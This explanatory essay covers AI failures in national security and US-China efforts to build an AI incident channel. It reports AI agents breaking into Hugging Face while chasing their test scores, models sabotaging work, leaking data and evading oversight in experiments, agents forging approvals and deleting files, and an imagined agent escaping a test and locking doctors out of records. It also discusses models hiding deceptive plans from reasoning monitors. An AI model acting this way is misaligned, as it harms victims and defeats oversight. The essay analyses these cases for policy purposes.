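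People made every important decision in this case, but they acted on information that AI had got wrong, so keeping humans in charge was not enough. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that, in nuclear decisions, AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would not deal with this problem.

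### An accident that became a miscalculation

The chatbot's error was an accident, but preparing to board the ship because of it was a miscalculation. The distinction matters because engineers can make chatbots more accurate, but only commanders can decide how much checking to require before they use force.

Better chatbots could even make such miscalculations more common if people checked their output less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of AI-assisted reports contain a serious error and reviewers catch 90 per cent of these errors. Two reports in every 1,000 then reach a commander with a serious error. If a better chatbot halves the error rate but reviewers catch only 70 per cent, the number rises to three.

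Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. One source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Another said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere, which is plausible, but a single unnamed source is not enough to establish how often they occur.

### How Washington responded to the ship incident

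The public learned about the incident from CNN roughly three to six months after it happened. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for investigations by inspectors general, who look into failures and misconduct inside government departments. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and to Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence.

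The senators treated the incident mainly as a failure of professional standards and oversight. They argued that intelligence reports should not circulate with AI-generated errors, particularly if they might lead to action against a nuclear-armed adversary. They also asked about a strike on Minab, in Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Neither account has been officially confirmed. The senators blamed the administration for treating safeguards as obstacles to adopting AI quickly. That criticism is consistent with the Pentagon's January strategy, but it is also politically useful to an opposition party.

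An inspector general can find out what went wrong inside the military but is less suited to asking how China would have understood a boarding. An investigation that covered only the analyst's methods could miss that question.

The Pentagon has a small office for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes a review of the office by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and by April the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve such problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

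The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the review's director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the Pentagon set out its principles for all its AI projects in a memo rather than a binding instruction.

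### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is an American company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test would score them.

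Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For at least four days, the victim knew about the attack but OpenAI had not identified itself as the source. In the imaginary dispute over the missing patrol aircraft, the two governments were at war by the fourth day. Hugging Face had no rival state to suspect and no military force to use, but a foreign defence ministry might have acted before the source was known.

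The companies led the response at first. OpenAI treated the breach as a safety failure. It contained the agents, paused part of its training for two weeks and published its report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, alongside an independent report by METR. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies by the end of September. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it is not good evidence that the government classified the breach as consumer harm.

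Criminal law would be hard to apply to the break-in. The main American law against hacking mostly covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A court cannot convict an AI agent, and prosecutors would have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in if the agents went beyond what their developers wanted. A civil claim for negligence would avoid the problem of proving intent, because the victim would only have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care.

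### The Medicare portal

In another case, an AI system gained access in June 2026 to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This access alone does not show that medical records leaked, but patients would be harmed most if they did.

Australian privacy law suits such a case better than criminal law because its duties do not depend on the intruder's motive. Patients need to know about a leak as much when the intruder is a malfunctioning program as when it is a thief. An organisation that suspects a serious leak of personal information should normally finish assessing it within 30 days. If the leak is likely to cause someone serious harm, the organisation must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected.

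The weakness of this approach is that it covers only personal information. An AI agent that disrupted a power station or entered a military network without touching anyone's records could do far more harm than a leak of personal data and still fall outside it.

### What each category leaves out

Officials can classify an intrusion by an AI agent in at least four ways, each of which leads to different questions:

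| Treated as | Who usually takes charge | First question | What they may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Police and prosecutors | Who meant to break in? | Failures that nobody intended |
| Safety failure | The developer or a safety investigator | What went wrong? | An outsider who caused or exploited the failure |
| Consumer harm | A consumer or privacy regulator | Did the organisation protect people? | Harm to another government |
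| National security matter | Defence and intelligence agencies | Which adversary is behind it? | Faults with no adversary, and lessons that other developers need |

In the first hours, officials may have to treat an intrusion as a possible attack, because an enemy might be responsible. The danger is that they will hold on to that first classification. An intelligence agency that starts by looking for a foreign government may take longer to ask an American AI company whether any of its AI agents are operating where they shouldn't be.

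### Treating misaligned AI as an insider

Security agencies already have one category, *insider risk*, that does not require hostile intent. It is the danger that someone with authorised access will harm an organisation, knowingly or not. It covers both the spy who sells secrets and the employee who sends a classified file to the wrong address.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) of the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, propose applying this category to AI models in government. They argue that AI models now have the kind of access insiders have, including to classified networks, and that more than 1.3 million people have used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. They add that models have sabotaged work, leaked information and tried to avoid oversight in experiments. Most existing rules refer to "a person"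 or "personnel", so programmes for finding dangerous insiders may not cover AI.

Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where they will use it, monitor it continuously and decide in advance which behaviour should lead them to revoke its access. They accept that a model that misbehaves in an artificial experiment may not do so in real use.

The proposal has a practical advantage because insider programmes already have staff and defence institutions understand them. An official who struggles to get money to prevent accidents may find it easier to get money to watch an insider. The proposal also directs attention to access, which agencies can limit without first settling whether a model has intentions.

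But Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Agencies deter human insiders partly with the threat of prison, and look for warning signs such as debts or grievances, but neither method works on a model. A human insider also usually acts alone, whereas thousands of people may be using copies of one model that all have the same fault.

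In the ship incident, the chatbot answered the analyst's question wrongly but, as far as anyone outside the military knows, did not exceed its access or hide anything. Monitoring for leaks and sabotage would therefore have found nothing unusual, and the analyst would still have needed someone to check the answer.

### When a better system makes the problem worse

Ordinary errors and misalignment need different remedies, according to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI in national security. Militaries have long dealt with unreliable systems. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Better engineering and testing can reduce such failures.

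A misaligned system pursues the wrong objective, so making it more capable may make it more dangerous. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had passed every earlier test because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had required the same behaviour. CNAS fears that a military system could similarly learn to win battles without regard for escalation, and that nobody would notice until a real crisis.

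By this distinction, the chatbot's mistake about the ship looks like unreliability, while the Hugging Face breach looks more like misalignment. If METR is right about their aim, the agents were pursuing something related to their score that their developers had not asked for, so greater accuracy would not necessarily have made them behave better.

CNAS recommends exercises in which a team plays a model that tries to get past its operators' controls. This is a good use of the military's habit of planning against enemies, and participants can test the controls this way without believing that the model is hostile.

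It also warns against punishing signs of misalignment too crudely. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes catch a plan to deceive the user. If the government rejected every model whose reasoning contained such a plan, developers might train models to stop writing the plans down without stopping the deception. Sagan found a similar problem in nuclear forces, where fear of punishment discouraged people from reporting mistakes.

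### Giving an accident an actor

Calling the AI an insider or an adversary helps an institution that mainly plans against enemies take an accident seriously. It can also hide the role of the people who made the accident possible. People decided to skip a review, send aircraft towards a Chinese ship and leave seven posts empty in the office for responsible AI. Managers who blame the model may replace it without examining those decisions.

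Secrecy is another drawback. Security agencies usually classify insider cases, because publishing the details can reveal how they watch their own networks. Some secrecy is reasonable for AI failures too, since a full account might help criminals repeat a break-in. But other developers need to know roughly what failed, and a foreign victim needs to know quickly that the intrusion was not deliberate.

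A victim that identifies the AI as the actor still does not know whether a government sent the agent. A state that had lost control of an agent would want the victim to believe the incident was an accident, but so would a state that had launched an attack and wanted to avoid retaliation. A claim that it was an accident is more convincing if it comes early, with evidence the victim can check. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it can help only if the officials who first see a failure recognise that they should report it to a rival.

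## Cold War agreements between rivals to prevent accidents

Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements on accidents and misunderstandings while continuing to build weapons against each other. They set up a hotline between their leaders, promised to warn each other of certain nuclear accidents, and wrote rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. These are *confidence-building measures*, which are usually voluntary and make rivals less likely to misread each other. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that such measures often lack verification or enforcement, so a government can easily abandon them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement called the Vienna Document.

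### What the two governments promised

| Agreement | Who tells whom | About what | How soon | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | One head of government tells the other | Anything the sender considers urgent | When the sender chooses, but the receiving government must deliver the message promptly | Nothing specified |
| Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | Each government tells the other | A possible nuclear detonation that is accidental, unauthorised or unexplained; unidentified objects on missile warning systems; planned missile launches towards the other country that go beyond the launching country's territory | Immediately for incidents, in advance for launches | The owner of the weapon tries to make it harmless or destroy it |
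| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Each navy tells the other's naval attaché, and warns sailors and pilots in general | Collisions and other incidents; planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft | Promptly for incidents, usually three to five days ahead for planned dangers | Officers from both navies review the year's incidents at an annual meeting |

The hotline required the least disclosure, since neither government had to reveal anything about its weapons. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), a telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language and gave the other four sets of teleprinters to print it. They split the cost of the cable.

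The 1971 agreement required more but left much to each government's judgement. A government had to improve its safeguards only as far as it thought necessary, and had to report a strange object on its radar only if the sighting could create a risk of nuclear war. Officers who cleared up a false alarm within minutes could argue that it had posed no such risk. After NORAD's false alarm in November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's 1983 alarm secret until the 1990s. The duty to report false alarms seems to have achieved little in these two cases, which were among those where it mattered most. Giving notice of a missile test is easier, because the government knows the date in advance and doesn't have to admit a mistake.

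### How leaders used the hotline

An official American history published with the memorandum says the United States used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) gives a less flattering account. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages during the war, and Johnson tried to reassure Moscow that he also wanted Israel to stop fighting. When the fighting in Syria continued, Kosygin threatened military action and warned of "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". In response, Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because Israel finished capturing the Golan Heights that day.

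Later leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a message on it during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Carter said that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency. A clear threat may still be safer than an unexplained fleet movement. Both governments kept the line and upgraded it, adding satellite links in the 1970s, fax in the 1980s and email in 2008. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange routine notices so that heads of government don't have to handle every problem.

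### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea. Aircraft flew low over ships, ships deliberately bumped each other, and both sides practised mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other and banned them from simulating attacks, shining lights at another ship's bridge or getting in the way of aircraft taking off and landing. It also banned pilots from performing aerobatics over ships. These rules were much more precise than the 1971 duty to report events that might create a risk of war, so a captain would usually know if he had broken one. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*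 attributes this speed to practical talks held away from political attention.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of their agreement. The agreement may not have caused the whole fall. The historian David Winkler, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, attributes the earlier rise in incidents partly to the Soviet naval build-up and the Vietnam War, which brought the two navies closer together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and U.S.-Soviet relations were improving in the same years. Governments also tend to sign such agreements after unusually bad years, which would probably have been followed by fewer incidents anyway.

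Individual cases are better evidence that the rules changed behaviour. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes an American admiral as saying that the US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure and the harassment stopped. This is one side's recollection, but relations were so poor at the time that general goodwill is unlikely to explain the change. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident.

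The agreement worked less well when the two governments disagreed about where ships could go. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union considered closed to them but where the Americans claimed a right of passage. The agreement still outlasted the Soviet Union. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that American and Russian delegations marked its fortieth anniversary together in 2012.

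### Sharing safety technology

A country can help a rival prevent accidents as well as tell it about them. A *permissive action link* is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. A soldier or thief who has the weapon can't arm it without the right code, and some locks disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The lock protects against unauthorised use, but not against a leader who orders a launch because of a false warning.

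The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, and American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. They revealed that the locks existed and what they did, but kept the designs and codes secret. The idea alone could help the Soviet Union because it already had skilled weapons engineers.

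More complex safety technology is harder to share this way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding, who compared how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

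China was keen to learn about civil nuclear safety. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that cooperation on nuclear science, power and civil safety began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. American and Chinese weapons laboratories also worked together in the 1990s on protecting nuclear material, until American accusations of Chinese spying ended the programme. American officials were more reluctant to help with locks for the weapons themselves. A country with reliable locks can spread its weapons among more bases or keep them ready to fire with less fear of theft, so help that prevents accidents may also make the arsenal more useful in a war.

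Helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons raised a similar problem of trust, even though Pakistan was an American partner. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on this help, which included training and detection equipment. Washington did not supply permissive action links, partly because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts such help. Pakistani officials also feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

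Civil nuclear security has been less sensitive, but NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that competition between the United States and China has derailed official talks even on this subject. Experts from the two countries still met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Whether accidents make cooperation easier

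It seems natural for rivals to cooperate against accidents, since neither wants one, and the history of the hotline gives this idea some support. In July 1962 the Soviet Union included better communications in its disarmament proposals, but would not separate them from the rest of its programme. In December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a direct line that the two governments could agree on separately, and the Soviet Union accepted less than four months later.

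However, the fear in that case came from a deliberate confrontation, and accidents alone led to agreement much more slowly. The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968, two months before the Soviet bomber crashed near the *Essex*, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The two governments did not sign the Accident Measures Agreement until 1971, when they were also negotiating limits on nuclear arms.

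Rough equality may have helped with the later agreements. By 1971 the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of long-range missiles, and Pedrozo describes its navy as equal to the American one. But the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons when it agreed to the hotline and described its locks, so not all cooperation required equality. Equality probably matters more when an agreement would restrict what the stronger side does or give the weaker side equal status.

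Pedrozo used this argument in 2012 against a similar naval agreement with China. He thought it would treat China's weaker navy as an equal and help it win a bigger budget, a concern about status that has little to do with whether ships would collide. His comparison of the fleets is also out of date, since he counted no Chinese aircraft carriers and China now has three. His other objections remain more relevant. Washington and Beijing disagree about whether American forces may conduct surveillance in the waters off China's coast, and civilian vessels do much of the harassment. In 2009, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels forced the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* to stop suddenly, and rules for navies alone would not have covered those cargo ships.

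### Calls that China did not answer

In 1998 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, and their defence ministries signed an agreement to consult each other about safety at sea. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days until the American ambassador negotiated their release. American diplomats had trouble reaching Chinese officials by telephone in the first hours. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under their 1998 agreement to discuss the collision until September.

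The United States and China later added a telephone line between their defence ministries and, in 2014, voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The line did not guarantee that anyone would answer. On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The Pentagon asked that day for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

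The refusal was deliberate. China had already suspended several military talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. When a government uses communication to show approval or disapproval, it is most likely to cut contact in a crisis, when a misunderstanding would do the most harm. Military talks resumed after the US and Chinese presidents met in November 2023.

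### Whether a safety net encourages risk

Chinese officials also have a strategic reason to be cautious about crisis hotlines, which they have reportedly compared to seat belts for a driver who intends to speed. If the United States expects a phone call to settle any collision, it may send more surveillance flights close to China. There is a similar worry that AI safety research will speed up deployment, and according to Hatz's summary, a model by Stafford and colleagues supports it.

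The objection is sound in principle, but a safeguard would have to encourage a lot of extra risk-taking to cancel out its benefit. If a hotline halved the chance of a collision leading to fighting, the United States would have to more than double its flights, with the same chance of collision on each, for the total risk of fighting to rise. There is little evidence that hotlines have increased risk-taking that much. Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria while exchanging messages with Moscow in 1967, but he might have done so without the hotline.

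This reply may not satisfy the country under surveillance, which would have to put up with the extra flights even if war became less likely. Rules of behaviour address its complaint better than a hotline does. The 1972 naval agreement required captains and pilots to stop certain dangerous actions, whereas a hotline only helps leaders deal with the results.

### What nuclear weapons had that AI lacks

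The Cold War record is most encouraging for simple communication, such as the planned US-China channel for AI incidents, because the 1963 hotline did not require the two sides to be equal or to accept inspections. A duty to report particular incidents, like the one in the 1971 agreement, would be harder to copy.

In 1971 officials could list the events that mattered, because nuclear detonations and missile launches are distinct physical events that sensors can often detect. AI is general-purpose and largely software, and a failure may look like an ordinary computer fault or a wrong answer. The sender of a missile is usually clear from its path, but the source of a cyberattack can be difficult to find quickly and reliably, as Jeanloz and Stubbs (2018) point out in *Governance and Security Through Stability*. They also attribute some of the success of nuclear diplomacy to the years or decades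 it took to develop the weapons. AI developers release new models every few months, so a list of reportable failures could soon be out of date.

Washington and Moscow also agreed about the harm they were trying to prevent. Experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and for this reason some of the researchers in Hatz's review doubt that the nuclear comparison is useful. Hatz replies that the comparison can still show which policies won't transfer. One example is permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. American officials could describe the locks without explaining how to build a better bomb, but a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon.

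The biggest practical difference may be who owns the technology. Governments controlled their nuclear weapons and would normally have heard about an accident first. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government can't warn a rival until a company has noticed the failure and reported it. Even if OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach as soon as it traced the attack to its own agents, the warning would have come nine days after the attack began.

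## US-China talks on AI safety and what holds them back

The American and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023. In September 2026 they committed in writing to a dialogue on AI risks and to an *incident channel*, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI failures. They have not announced which failures would count, who would answer the line or what would follow a warning. The talks have continued despite the two countries' rivalry, but the rivalry has limited them to subjects on which neither side has to give up much.

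### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The presidents authorised talks between officials, who met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed this as an academic worry and quickly turned to US controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

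Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought runaway AI seemed abstract to them because Chinese companies were mainly applying AI to existing industries, while American companies were trying to match the full range of human abilities. Daniel Remler, a State Department official who took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in that goal and thinks it is behind in the race, though not by choice. These are all American interpretations, and a Chinese delegate could have replied that export controls belonged in the discussion because chips largely determine who can build advanced AI.

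Biden and Xi met again in November 2024, in Lima, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese government's summary made the same point. The statement was easier to accept than a limit on AI development, since neither government had said it wanted machines to make that decision. It included no way to check compliance. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest.

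### The reversal after Mythos

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that by May they were quietly discussing an emergency channel ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing, because the model had alarmed both governments.

Officials saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and hospitals. It had not caused an accident, so their alarm was at least partly about attack. A warning line does little to stop a deliberate attack, but it would help if such a model escaped control. The prospect of a rival owning something like Mythos may therefore have persuaded officials who would not have acted on the danger of accidents alone.

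Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the AI race would take everything.

### Written commitments and spoken ones

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed the dialogue at that meeting, according to War on the Rocks. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, and China's State Council published its own version the next day.

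ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical texts. Both governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". This difference in terms is probably harmless, but officials could disagree about whether an ordinary chatbot's mistake counts as a super intelligence incident.

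Later announcements rest on weaker evidence:

| Commitment | Who has stated it |
|---|---|
| Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both governments, in writing |
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September 2026) | Both governments, in writing |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments, in writing |
| An exchange of methods for testing models before release (November 2026) | Bessent, in a speech, as something he expected |
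| Human involvement in major military actions (November 2026) | Bessent, in a television interview |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November 2026) | Trump, at a press conference |

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Chinese accounts of the meeting are more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for better communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The Czech Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti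 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a rule. In the same interview, Bessent also said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, which covers far more than major operations. Neither government has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation. Even a strict rule would not have prevented the mistake over the Chinese ship, because people were already making the decisions.

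Trump announced the guardrails on 20 November, two months after saying he was reluctant to add any. He gave no details of what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The next round of talks was scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Officials were still arranging the agenda and participant list earlier that month.

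### What a working channel needs

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Some reporting rules already exist, but they were written for other purposes. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to tell the state about most critical safety incidents. Chinese rules from the same year give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. If an American company's AI system broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would probably report it long before the company had to.

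The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) cites a British count of 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Typically, an agent forged a user's approval or deleted files, and most incidents did no serious harm. Officials who received ten such warnings a day would soon stop reading them carefully. If only one incident in a hundred met the threshold, they would receive about three warnings a month.

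Experts disagree about which incidents would trigger a warning. Triolo suggests that an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, because an intrusion is often visible before anyone knows how much harm it will do, but it would also produce more of them and expose companies more often.

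Huxiu columnist Wang Zhiyuan asks who would decide whether an incident qualified. If one government wrote the definition, he argues, that government could use the line whenever it liked. He adds that neither side could check the other's account of a failure, because companies keep their models and code secret. A simple answer would be for each government to judge its own incidents against a shared list of examples and let the other ask about anything it had noticed.

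The channel would also need people to answer alerts. Triolo thinks it would need technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, argues that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

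The two militaries already have their own contacts, including talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But economic officials run the AI dialogue. A warning sent through it could reach a commerce ministry without reaching the officers watching for an attack, who would need it.

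### An imaginary escape

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent when the agent leaves its test environment and gets into the network of a hospital group in Chengdu. It changes the staff's passwords to keep its access, so doctors can no longer open patients' records. The times below are invented.

| Hours after the break-in | Step | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The hospital tells the Chinese authorities | Little, since Chinese rules cover this |
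| 8 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia | Whether they should ask Washington about it |
| 20 | The developer notices and stops the agent | How closely it must watch its tests |
| 22 | The developer tells the US government | Which agency to tell, and how soon |
| 26 | American officials decide to warn China | The threshold |
| 27 | An American official contacts a Chinese one | Both of their names |
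| 28 | The American explains what happened | What the message must contain, and who may see it |
| 30 | China decides how to respond | Whether it must reply or share evidence |

In this example, Chinese investigators know for nineteen hours that the attack came from American servers but hear nothing from Washington. They could reasonably suspect American intelligence. The delay is short compared with OpenAI's nine-day delay in the Hugging Face case.

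The explanation could be brief. China would need the addresses the agent used, the time it stopped and instructions for restoring the passwords, but not the model's design or the software flaw that let the agent in. The hospital would need to know about the flaw to repair it. If American hospitals used the same software, however, US officials might want to fix theirs before telling anyone.

China could confirm from its own records that the traffic had stopped when the Americans said it had. This would show that the Americans controlled the agent by then, but not that the break-in was an accident, because an attacker could also stop on time. However, an attacker would rarely report a break-in that China had not yet found, so sending the first message quickly matters more than making it complete.

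### How rivalry discourages sharing

A government may turn down a deal that benefits it if its rival would benefit more. In a 1988 article, the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *U* is how a state values the deal, *V* is its own gain, *W* is its rival's gain and *k* is how much it minds the difference. Suppose American companies teach Chinese ones to control AI agents, and on some common scale the United States gains 2 and China gains 6. The deal is worth 2 − 4*k* to Washington, which will refuse it if *k* is above 0.5. If both gain 4 from an incident channel, the deal is worth 4 to each of them however much they care about relative gains. This may help explain why they agreed to a channel before they agreed to share any technology.

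Remler's comments reflect the concern about relative gains. He wants the administration to approach the talks with "clear-eyed expectations" based on American interests. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China presents itself as the weaker party and wins concessions. It cites as an example China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which many in Washington now think hurt American companies.

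Safety methods may also make a rival's AI more useful to its military, and Americans already worry about what Chinese companies take without permission. In April 2026 a White House office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale through *distillation*, training a new model on an existing model's answers, and of deliberately removing the safety protections in the process. An official who believed this would hesitate to share safety methods, but might also conclude that the copied models need them.

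Reporting an accident shows a rival which controls failed, and perhaps that the company had an unreleased model powerful enough to get past them. China may also have a domestic obstacle to reporting. According to War on the Rocks, its government treats AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Local officials might therefore be even more afraid of admitting a failure to Beijing than Beijing would be of admitting it to Washington.

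The suspicion of a trap has persisted since Geneva, and American policy gives it some support. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint. Bessent's department therefore proposes AI safety cooperation and also helped draft new limits on Chinese AI. He may see no contradiction, but a Chinese official could easily read the safety proposals as part of the effort to limit Chinese AI.

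Some Americans are suspicious of China, too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says they wonder whether its stated focus on practical uses of AI is a "fake out" for a secret programme to match human intelligence. An offer to exchange views will not reassure a government that suspects this.

In September the negotiators avoided the worst of the problem by leaving chips out of the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. Export controls had dominated the talks in Geneva. Leaving them out made agreement easier, but it also meant the governments did not discuss the policy China objects to most.

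### Which topics expose least

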